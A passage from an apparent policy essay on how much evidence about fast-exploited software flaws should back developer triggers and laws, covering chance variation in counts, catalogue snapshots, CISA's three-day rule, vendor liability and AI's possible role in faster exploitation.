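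Incident counts also vary by chance. VulnCheck counts about 200 flaws per half-year that were exploited within a month of publication, and random variation gives the difference between two such counts a standard deviation of about 20. A trigger set at a 10% rise would therefore go off by chance in roughly one half-year in six. A trigger set at 30% would almost never do so, but it would miss a real rise of 20% about five times out of six. No trigger avoids both errors with numbers this small. A developer can combine the count with tests of what its model can do. These tests also help identify the cause of a rise in exploitation, because the count does not show which model, if any, was responsible.

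A threshold therefore has to meet nearly all of the standard, and the snapshots matter most. CIRCL's bulk import of June 2026 would have set off a trigger that counted new entries by arrival date.

**A law** binds people who never saw the data and is hard to undo, so it should meet all ten requirements for the evidence it depends on, and someone other than the publisher should have tested whether the numbers are valid. A law often depends on only part of the evidence behind a headline claim. CISA's three-day rule applies only to flaws with evidence of real attacks, so it depends on good evidence about each flaw and hardly at all on the yearly average. Making software vendors liable for insecure products, as the Clock's signatories want, is a question of who should pay for damage, and the case for it would be much the same if time-to-exploit had not changed since 2018. By contrast, a duty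 to recheck certified products whenever AI capabilities advance does depend on AI being the cause of the change in time-to-exploit.

Legislators who can't wait can pass a temporary rule based on a warning and give it an end date. They can also write into it the count that would justify renewal, specifying which flaws to count, from which catalogues, over how many days, and using a copy of the catalogues saved on what date.
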